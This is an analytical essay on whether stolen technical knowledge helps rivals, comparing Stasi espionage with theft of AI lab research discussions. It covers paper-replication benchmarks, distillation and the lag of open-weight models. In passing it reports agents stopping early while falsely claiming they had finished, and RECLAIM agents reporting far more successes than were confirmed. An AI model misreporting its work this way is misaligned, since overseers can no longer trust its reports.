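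Buying finished chips was often easier. In 1985 Gerhardt Ronneberger, who bought embargoed electronics for the Stasi, negotiated with a South Korean manufacturer for about 50,000 simpler chips. The manufacturer asked for about half the price an East German company charged and agreed to print an East German maker's name on the chips. During the talks, one of Ronneberger's colleagues blurted out that the main purpose was to save face with the country's leadership. A government that wants to announce a success by a certain date has little reason to check whether its factories have learned anything.

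Macrakis argues that the Stasi was good at collecting secrets but that industry had trouble using them. She blames the weak economy, but also the Stasi, which became so absorbed in running agents and catching spies that it lost sight of what the secrets were for. Secrecy made this worse, because scientists make progress by discussing their work openly. In her view, the Stasi overestimated how much stolen technology could do for the country.

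Macrakis asks whether espionage let East Germany catch up in high technology, which it plainly did not, while Glitz and Meyersson ask whether the country would have been even further behind without it. Their conclusions can both be right in electronics, where the productivity gap widened over the period even though the sector received far more stolen items than any other and the Stasi was collecting more than ever by 1988. According to the 2017 draft, the gap would have widened much more without the spying.

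### Limits of the comparison

The Stasi collected objects as well as text. Biermann asked for both documents and samples, and other agents smuggled semiconductors and computer equipment. The register counts a report and a chip as one item each, so the published results don't show how much the documents alone helped. A sample can reveal things its makers never wrote down, and a smuggled machine can be used immediately. The effect of text alone was therefore probably smaller than the total effect.

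East Germany also had continuing access for two decades through informants, who could look for what a particular company had requested. A single copy of a research forum provides neither continuing access nor a way to request specific information. The embargo also closed off many legal ways to get Western technology, so East Germany had fewer alternatives to theft than most companies do today. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists the embargo, the planned economy and changes in spying methods as reasons for caution, but describes the main lessons as relevant to modern states with strong central governments.

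More recent evidence is mostly about the victims. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies, about 80% of which benefited China. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by around 40% within five years. There was no such fall at companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully, which suggests that the theft caused it.

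A victim's losses are a poor guide to how much a thief has gained. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China increased its share of the world market. They are less sure of these industry results, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Chinese companies may also have gained in their home market, which export figures do not cover.

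Raising productivity is also different from reaching a capability first, since a factory that wastes less material becomes more productive even if it makes nothing new.

The time saved by a productivity gain depends on how fast productivity is already growing. East German productivity grew by about 1.3% a year in the average sector, so a 15% gain was equal to about eleven years of growth. At 5% a year, the same gain would equal about three years.

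## What AI research discussions contain and how much can be used from text alone

The Stasi took chips and machines as well as documents, so its haul is a poor guide to the value of text alone. AI research is a better case, because much of what a lab knows, apart from its trained models, can take the form of text. A reader with suitable computers can start testing a new training method the same day, without making or preparing any physical parts.

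### Three kinds of insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly enough to cover working code as well as ideas, but exclude model weights, raw training data and general knowledge that is already public. They sort insights by the stage at which they apply:

- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers were making language models too large for the computing power they had, and that a smaller model trained on more text did better at the same cost. This is known as the Chinchilla result, after the model that demonstrated it.
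- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Low-rank adaptation, from 2021, adapts a model to a new task by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original weights alone.
- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better when people use it. In speculative decoding, from 2022, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than having the large model write them one at a time.

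All three examples take a sentence or two to explain, but they help different people. The Chinchilla result mainly helps someone about to train a large model, while low-rank adaptation and speculative decoding help anyone who can download one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams can use cheap techniques of this kind to improve publicly available models. A rival without the chips for a frontier training run could therefore still benefit from parts of a stolen forum.

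The study also lists six properties of insights, four of which affect how easily an insight leaks. Size is the amount of information needed to convey the insight. Access is the number of staff who need the insight for their work. The medium is whatever holds the insight, such as a document, a program or somebody's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product. Anyone could see from OpenAI's o1 that letting a model reason at length helps, but a subtle training trick may not be visible in the product.

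Transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want an insight. A transferable insight works on other models, chips and tasks. An insight's shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or others find it.

An insight is most worth stealing from a forum if staff have put it into words, outsiders cannot observe it, and it works on the rival's own models. The Chinchilla result probably met all three conditions until DeepMind published it. A fix for one lab's custom training system might not work anywhere else.

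### A kilobyte and two terabytes

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI companies. Dean assumed that a thief would need to take about 1 kilobyte of data to steal a month's key secrets, and about 2 terabytes to steal a frontier model's weights. The second figure is two billion times the first, although Dean calls the difference about a million-fold. A kilobyte is roughly 1,000 characters, or fewer than 200 words, which a person could memorise.

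Both numbers are assumptions, but the one for weights is easy to check against a real model. Alibaba (2026) says its Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights anyone can now download, has 2.4 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. At two bytes each, they would take up 4.8 terabytes. Vercel, a company that provides access to AI models, puts the full weights at about 4.89 terabytes. Versions that store each number less precisely are smaller, so 2 terabytes is a reasonable rough figure.

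The kilobyte figure is much harder to check. Dean imagined ranking everything a lab had learned in the past month by usefulness, taking the top 10 kilobytes, and counting a theft as successful if it obtained a tenth of that, or one kilobyte. A stolen forum does not come with such a ranking, so a rival would have to find the most useful material itself. If 1,000 employees each write 500 words on each of 20 working days, they produce 10 million words a month. The top 10 kilobytes would be only about 1,700 of those words, or one in 6,000.

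An employee who steals the material can also rank it. Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at a leading lab had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. But Dean also listed messaging platforms among the ways to steal secrets without an insider's help, and the OpenAI breach was this kind of theft.

A kilobyte is enough only if the reader already has a similar training system, because explaining how to build one would take far more text.

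### What a forum holds that papers leave out

Even researchers who want others to reproduce their work leave things out of their papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could rebuild published research, and supplemented each paper with clarifications from its authors. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 100 papers and could take the computing time an experiment needed directly from only 20 of them. For seven papers, the model or configuration file the authors released had a different setting from the one in the paper.

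A lab's forum would probably supply many of these missing details. The table sorts the forum's likely contents by how useful they would be to a reader at another company.

| Material | What a reader could use at once | What needs experiments to confirm | What stays with the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | A list of approaches to postpone | Whether they also fail in the reader's system | A sense of whether the idea or its execution was at fault |
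| Settings | Starting values for a similar model | The best values for another size of model or other data | Knowing what to change first when training goes wrong |
| Data mixtures | The proportions of code, web pages and other sources | Whether the same proportions suit the reader's data | An eye for good training data |
| Debugging | Fixes for faults in shared software and chips | Whether a similar fault has the same cause | Skill at tracing a fault nobody has seen before |
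| Plans and priorities | What the lab is betting on, and when it hopes to finish | Whether the bet will pay off | The judgement behind the choice |

Debugging advice is probably the easiest to use, because AI companies buy many of the same chips and use much of the same free software. Salunkhe and colleagues ran their test on machines with an unusual type of processor, and some standard software packages had no ready-made version for it. One AI system failed on five papers for this reason. Another faced the same gaps and, on one paper, built the missing package from its source code. One forum message explaining the fix could spare everyone with the same machines that work. It would usually save them hours or days, but it wouldn't help a company with different machines.

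Settings are easy to copy, but they may not suit a rival's model. The learning rate, for example, controls how much each step of training changes the model, and the best value often depends on the model's size. A rival training a larger model than the one in the notes would have to adjust it. The notes would still narrow the search. Using small models, the rival might test five values near the stolen one instead of 25 across a much wider range.

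Notes on data mixtures often depend on something outside the forum. A message might say that a model improved when 60% of its training text was web pages that had passed the lab's newest filter. A rival could copy the 60%, but the filter is a program, and the OpenAI hacker reportedly saw none of the company's code. The rival would have to write its own filter and test whether the same proportion still worked.

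Reports of failure can save a rival from wasting computing power, but they can also discourage it from trying a good idea. Suppose a lab tries a method in January, fails, and abandons it. In March an engineer finds that a programming error caused the failure. A rival that copied the forum in February would know only that the method had failed. It might then avoid a method that its own staff would otherwise have tried successfully.

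### Rebuilding research from a paper

Nobody has published an experiment in which outsiders try to use a lab's stolen messages. The closest substitute is attempts to reproduce published papers. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, the researcher Edward Raff reports that he tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. An expert working from text can therefore often, but not always, succeed.

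PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, gave the same kind of work to AI agents, models that can run programs and use other tools over many steps. The agents received 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and had to write all the code themselves. They could search the web but not look at the original authors' code or anyone else's replication. After an agent finished, the researchers reran its program on a clean computer to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

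The researchers worked with an author of each paper to break the job into 8,316 small requirements in all. Each concerns whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. A separate AI model marks each requirement as passed or failed, and the final score is a weighted average. A score of 50% therefore means an agent completed about half the work, possibly without reproducing any paper's main result.

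The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models each scored less than 10%. Most agents often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers prevented o1 from stopping early and told it to work in small steps, its score rose to 24.4%.

The researchers also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead in the first few hours because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

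A cheaper version of the test marks only whether the code looks right, and o1 scored 43.4% on it. This is nearly twice its best score on the full test, so writing plausible code from a description was easier for o1 than reproducing the described results. A company with stolen notes needs the results, because a training program with a subtle mistake can run for weeks without reporting an error and produce a poor model.

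### The agents of 2026

Agents have improved greatly since then. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*, Alibaba's model scored 93 on PaperBench in 2026. The Decoder does not specify whether this was on the full test or the code-only version, but 93 is more than twice o1's score on either.

A written description was also enough for the model to reproduce a paper's results and improve on its method within a week. Alibaba gave the model a paper on how to select training data for reasoning, but no code. Over about 125 hours, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test.

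Salunkhe and colleagues obtained much lower figures in September 2026. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference, and chose one central result from each for an agent to reproduce. They also sorted the papers by what their authors had released, and ran each of four agents once on every paper.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
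| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

These rates are so far below 93 for several reasons. An agent succeeded only if it matched one particular number, whereas PaperBench gives credit for partial work. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and three of their four agents used relatively small or inexpensive models. Their results measure what a cheap agent can do in one attempt, and the best systems available to a well-funded rival would probably do much better.

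Still, having the code seems to help a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four overall, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with everything and 12% of those without code. The two groups contained different papers, however, and those without code may have been harder to reproduce. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training. But if even part of the difference is due to the code, a thief who takes only discussions gains less than one who also takes the code.

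The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents that succeeded usually checked the rebuilt part before spending computing time on it.

A forum may be more useful than a paper for checking a replication. A paper typically reports final results, while colleagues on a forum also post intermediate ones, such as how quickly the error fell in the first thousand steps. A rival could compare its own early results with those figures and find a mistake before paying for a full run.

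A strict procedure can also make up for some of the agents' carelessness. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the researchers had an agent turn each claim in a paper into a target, and accepted the work only when files in its workspace provided evidence for every target. In twelve runs on four papers, the agent met all 158 targets it set. The runs still differed in how they divided up a paper and how closely their numbers matched the original. Four papers are also too few to show how widely the method works.

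Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort in 2026, a 19-day event in which 1,221 volunteers used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers but fully reproduced only 266, or 12%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some failures came from missing material or from tests that were too small, so not every failure means the text was inadequate.

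### Faster use of stolen text

Agents could help a rival search a stolen forum as well as build what it finds there. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade each attempt from its logs and saved results. Grading an attempt took minutes, and the model's verdicts on whether attempts had succeeded mostly agreed with human graders' verdicts. A similar model could search 10 million words for every mention of a failed run. However, the grader had precise instructions about what to look for, and a rival searching for the most important idea of the month would have to recognise it without such instructions.

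Trying ideas on a small scale is also cheap. The attempts in RECLAIM cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed success. At $12.21 per attempt, a rival could have an agent try 1,000 ideas from a forum for about $12,000. Many attempts would fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so the rival might wrongly discard some good ideas, but it could afford to retry the promising ones.

Agents help weaker rivals most, because a company with excellent engineers could already turn a clear description into working code. A company without such engineers can now download a model that does some of that work, so agents replace part of the absorptive capacity that Iraq could not buy for its bomb project.

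But the same agents can also help a rival find ideas without stealing them, so it would have reached those ideas sooner on its own. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several systems built to search for ideas. In one of them, Autoresearch by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and measures whether each change helps. Qwen3.8-Max did something similar when it tested 18 ideas and beat the results of the paper it had been given.

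Suppose a rival would need 20 weeks to discover a method on its own and six weeks to rebuild it from stolen notes. The theft saves 14 weeks. If AI agents cut the rebuilding to two weeks but don't speed up discovery, the theft saves 18 weeks. If they also cut discovery to eight weeks, the theft saves only six. Better agents could therefore make stolen notes easier to use but less valuable.

Agents will probably speed up discovery most where a quick, cheap measurement shows whether an idea works. Where testing a method takes a large, expensive experiment, discovery may stay slow while coding gets faster, and theft would then save more time than before.

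### Agents leave a written record

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) also argued that companies are putting practical know-how into digital form so that AI agents can use it, which makes more of it possible to steal. He told a commission that advises the US Congress that China had benefited from stealing blueprints, but that knowing how to make them work is more useful. His example was the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which is hard to build even from stolen designs. Keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

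An engineer who fixes a software fault may not tell anyone how, but an agent's transcript normally contains every command it ran and every error message it received, including those from failed attempts. The transcripts that Salunkhe and colleagues published from their test contain the kind of practical detail that laser builders in the 1970s had to learn by visiting one another.

Some organisations have agents keep even fuller records. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for agents at the event that Abid describes, requires each agent to set up a logbook before it starts, record its work as it goes and finish with a summary. The event produced 6,816 logbooks. An AI lab that kept similar records of its own research would have a searchable account of what it had tried and how, and a thief could copy all of it at once.

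The 2023 breach happened too early for the hacker to have found many transcripts from AI agents. A thief who copied the equivalent systems today might find them alongside the staff's conversations, and could learn much more about how the work was done.

The summaries in such records are not always true, however. In RECLAIM, agents reported 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed. A rival who stole only the agents' final reports would get many false conclusions. The complete logs and results are far more useful, because a rival could use them to catch these errors without rerunning any experiments, as the grader did.

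### Judgement about what to try

People at a lab still make decisions that its agents do not. Salunkhe and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but judge for themselves which results to trust. Researchers often call the ability to choose promising problems "taste". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Karpathy's description of a student proposing a problem to an adviser, who weighs its importance, difficulty and history in a split second. The student can see the verdict on the adviser's face. Students gradually acquire this sense too.

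The essay also cites the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who reported that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste still. It concludes that spies cannot easily pass taste on. This protects a leading lab more if its best researchers have much better taste than those at the next-best lab, but the essay does not establish whether they do. Professors have decades more experience than students, whereas senior researchers at competing labs often have similar training.

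A rival can benefit from a lab's good research taste without acquiring it, because the lab's discussions record what its best researchers decided. If they drop four projects and put everyone on a fifth, the rival can do the same without understanding why. But a copied decision helps only until the next one is due, so a rival without continuing access soon has to rely on its own judgement again.

Judgement may also be partly learnable from records. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories, describes a fairly small model trained on 310 tasks from 100 published papers. The model directs a much larger coding agent, and together they do better than the agent alone. The developers say they are giving the small model an intuition for research problems that the instructions do not fully specify. A rival with years of another lab's messages might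 similarly train a model on how that lab's researchers responded to each result.

Replicating a paper is easier to learn than choosing a new direction, because the paper shows what a correct result looks like. Without a known result to check against, AI models have been unreliable judges of research. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI reviewers gave a set of AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. Models have improved since, but a company that relied on one to pick the best ideas from a stolen forum would still be taking a risk.

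### Experiments too large to repeat

All this evidence comes from small experiments. PaperBench gave each agent one modest chip, and RECLAIM allowed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A lab that trained a frontier model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours, 225,000 times RECLAIM's limit.

In RECLAIM, the agents did worse on the larger experiments. They succeeded in one of 48 attempts at the papers with the 96-hour allowance, using only 6% of the computing time available. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that the papers needing more computing were also more complicated, in which case extra chips alone would not have helped.

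Developers can partly get round the problem by testing an idea on several small models and extrapolating to larger ones. They can often do this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used. A rival could do the same to check whether a stolen method's advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger. But small tests would miss faults that appear only in a full-sized run.

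*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* connects the value of theft to a debate about scale. Some researchers believe that existing techniques will eventually produce extremely capable AI if developers make the models large enough. If they are right, a rival would gain little from stealing new theoretical ideas but could still gain from learning how to prepare the data or assemble the computing power. Even the writer Gwern Branwen, a prominent supporter of this view, warns against underestimating "the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes" to repeat such work.

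Messages about full-sized runs may be among the most valuable on a forum, because a rival cannot produce the same information cheaply. They are also the hardest to verify. A rival can follow advice to change one setting at little cost, even if it isn't sure the advice is correct, but before redesigning a whole model it may want to test the new design at full size, which could cost nearly as much as the original experiment.

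## How quickly AI know-how spreads without theft

A stolen idea helps a rival only until the rival would have had it anyway. The faster ideas spread by other routes, such as published papers and new employees, the less the rival can gain from theft.

Learning of a method two months early can occasionally give a rival a better model more than two months sooner. Companies start large training runs at intervals, so a rival that learns of a method in February instead of April might use it in a run that starts in March instead of one that starts in September, and would have the better model six months sooner. But if the rival starts a run every six months, learning two months early lets it catch an earlier run only about one time in three, so the average gain is still two months.

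### What insiders know early

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated how far ahead of outsiders the staff of AI companies are. He and Anders compared two ways Shlegeris could learn more, which were joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and owning a crystal ball that shows what he would otherwise know some months later. He guessed that the job would be about as useful as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead.

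He reached this figure by considering three subjects. Employees have their biggest advantage in safety work, such as knowing how companies train a model's character. They also see new models early, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. He thought algorithms and model designs had mattered least, because companies have few big secrets there and these rarely affect safety. Company staff he asked gave a similar figure, but he was not very sure of it and hoped someone would run a proper survey.

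The estimate is of how useful the information would be for making AI safe, to someone who already hears a lot from researchers inside the companies. A rival would care most about the training methods and data mixtures that Shlegeris gave little weight, so it might gain more than he would. A foreign company that hears less gossip might also gain more. But a thief with one copy of a forum lacks an employee's continuing access.

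### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models such as o1 are the best-dated example of an AI secret spreading:

- By November 2023 at the latest, OpenAI had begun the work behind o1, under the name Q*.
- In September 2024, it released o1.
- On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

OpenAI therefore kept the work secret for about ten months, and about four more months passed before anyone could download a similar model, R1. Raschka (2026) measures the second interval as 130 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting from the date a publicly available closed model first reached R1's score.

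In principle, a thief who took the idea to DeepSeek in November 2023 could have given the company up to 14 months' notice. DeepSeek probably could not have used all of that time, because a reasoning method needs a capable model to work on, and DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on, only in December 2024.

OpenAI did not explain how to train a reasoning model like o1, but competitors could learn from o1 that the approach worked. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough persuades others to put far more effort into the same thing. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had mainly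 needed to know that the approach was worth pursuing, and it could have learned that much earlier from a few lines of OpenAI's internal messages.

DeepSeek had more to go on than the existence of o1. According to a 2026 advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the company had been systematically collecting the outputs of American models since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. It also did original research. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that some of DeepSeek's methods were new and that American companies had privately discovered others first. The four months therefore reflect both imitation and original work.

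Epoch AI describes how a small academic team took seven months or less to build RoseTTAFold, a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or the details of its training. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team published its work on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published those details.

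### The Chinchilla scaling laws

In March 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla result that developers should train smaller models on more text. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. They do not say when those people learned it, so it is unclear how long the secret lasted. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the two companies may not have discovered it separately.

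Outsiders would have learned much less about this result from existing products than they learned about reasoning from o1. A user can notice that a model takes time to think, but cannot see how many parameters it has or how much text it was trained on. A company that did not know the result had to run its own experiments, hear about it from someone who knew, or wait for the paper.

Anthropic and DeepMind would have gained nothing by stealing the result from OpenAI if they already had it. A company without it could have gained from the theft, but only until March 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic could not make the secret last longer by staying silent, because DeepMind was free to publish, and the first lab to publish a shared result ends the advantage for every lab that has it.

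Developers have since moved away from the exact recipe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025, recent models with downloadable weights had been trained on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla laws recommend, probably in part because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A thief who stole only the recommended ratio would have had to update it within a few years.

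### Papers, staff and rumour

DeepSeek's papers show that a company behind the leaders can publish methods they kept secret. CSIS found that DeepSeek described nearly all its technical innovations in great detail, including methods that American companies had found but not disclosed. Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results, and American AI companies began adapting the new techniques.

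Buck and Anders say that outsiders can also learn about many aspects of training from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These aspects include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The models' developers still keep some things secret, such as the mixture of training data.

Secrets also move when researchers change jobs. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in her written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets to new employers in their heads. Companies can't easily stop researchers from using what they remember, but taking an employer's files is a crime. In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking large volumes of confidential information from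 Google, much of it about AI chips.

Staff moves probably help American companies and their close partners more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek's technical team seems to have trained almost entirely in China, so people who had worked at American labs probably contributed little to its speed. A Chinese company might therefore gain more from stolen forum discussions than would an American competitor that can hire the researchers who wrote them.

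Rumour is faster but less reliable. Shlegeris says some AI companies track rumours about their competitors well, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important secrets. But he also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about its work on reasoning. Even in a small, talkative community, an important idea can stay inside one company for months.

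### Distillation

A company can also learn from a competitor's model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The leading American companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, so a competitor that does so breaks its contract. It may also use false accounts to get access.

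The known scale of distillation attacks grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to a Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

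Even the smaller figure represents a lot of training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Each of the three companies averaged a third of that, which is roughly 8 to 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1.

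Experts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies. The three US agencies describe it as the core of the companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on China, also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and several other factors mattered at least as much. Her evidence was older and entirely public, but none of these sources provides a measurement that would settle the question.

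CNAS explains why it is difficult to measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. Researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need data that only the companies have. Comparing finished models is not enough. A Chinese model might be good at programming because its developer copied answers from American models or because the developer chose to focus on programming.

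Epoch AI tentatively concludes from smaller experiments that distillation could make training several times more efficient. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics exam, close to R1's 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9%, so a very small model cannot learn everything from R1's answers. Developers who want strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still have to do a lot of reinforcement learning themselves.

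Buck and Anders point out that distillation can make the gap between two companies' models smaller than the gap in their know-how. Suppose a leading company releases a model in January, and a follower trains on its answers and matches its scores in May. The models are four months apart, but if the follower would have needed until November using only its own methods, it is ten months behind in know-how.

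The leader therefore has more secrets worth stealing than the scores suggest. But stealing them may do little to improve the follower's next model, because distillation already provides some of the same benefit. The stolen know-how would matter more if the leader later stopped the follower from using its models.

Differences in computing power distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Followers usually have fewer chips, so their methods may be better than their scores suggest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

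### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka calculated that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score on a general index of AI ability 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day each day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

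Other tests give different results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluates Chinese models with public and private tests, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has measured skill at cyberattacks, and Clark quotes the results in *Import AI 465* (2026). The table compares both sets of results with figures from Epoch AI.

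| Source | Date | Models | Time behind the best closed or US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
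| Clark, quoting the British institute | July 2026 | Recent open-weight models, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months |

Followers tend to look better on public tests than on private ones, probably because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The model scored 98.6% on a public mathematics test, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 41.7% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, while GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

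Followers also catch up at different speeds in different skills. Raschka found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind when it came out. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind in writing cyberattacks and suggests distillation as a possible reason.

The House Homeland Security Committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a Chinese model that reportedly matched an American one from about five months earlier. That gap is close to six months and within the range the British institute had already measured.

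These comparisons cover only models that people outside the company can use or test. A leading lab may have had an equally good model for some time before releasing it, so its staff may be further ahead than the table shows.

### Why copying does not make up for missing chips

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concludes that companies that spend so much less probably can't make up the difference by using what others discover, because they would need to gain much more from copying than their richer competitors do. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage.

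Ideas also flow in both directions. DeepSeek's published methods for saving computing power may help American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies can use them on many more chips. Researchers move both ways between richer and poorer labs.

Copying takes time as well. A company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months while the leader moves further ahead. In practice, it would also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy what others have found.

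Economists have found that companies benefit from each other's knowledge as it spreads, but the measured effects are modest. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of AI ability, so this is only a rough guide.

Epoch AI thinks distillation helps poorer companies more than copying methods does, and might shrink a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. It admits its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change its conclusion. Its argument is about whether followers can compete at the frontier, so they could still be only a few months behind.

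Unlike ordinary copying, theft can happen before a product is released, and the victim learns nothing in return. A rival that steals a method while the leader is still training its model could start its own training run months earlier than one that waits for the release, but it would still have to train with the chips it has.

### If one lab pulls ahead

Buck and Anders expect the gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink at first. They doubt that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Even when Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos in 2026, it published test results within a month of starting to use the model internally.

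They think this could reverse if one company's AI systems greatly speed up its own research. A company that was sure of its lead would have less reason to release its best models and could use them internally instead. They also expect gossip to dwindle. Products may reveal less too, as companies sell finished applications, such as research assistants and programming tools, that show users less of what the model is doing.

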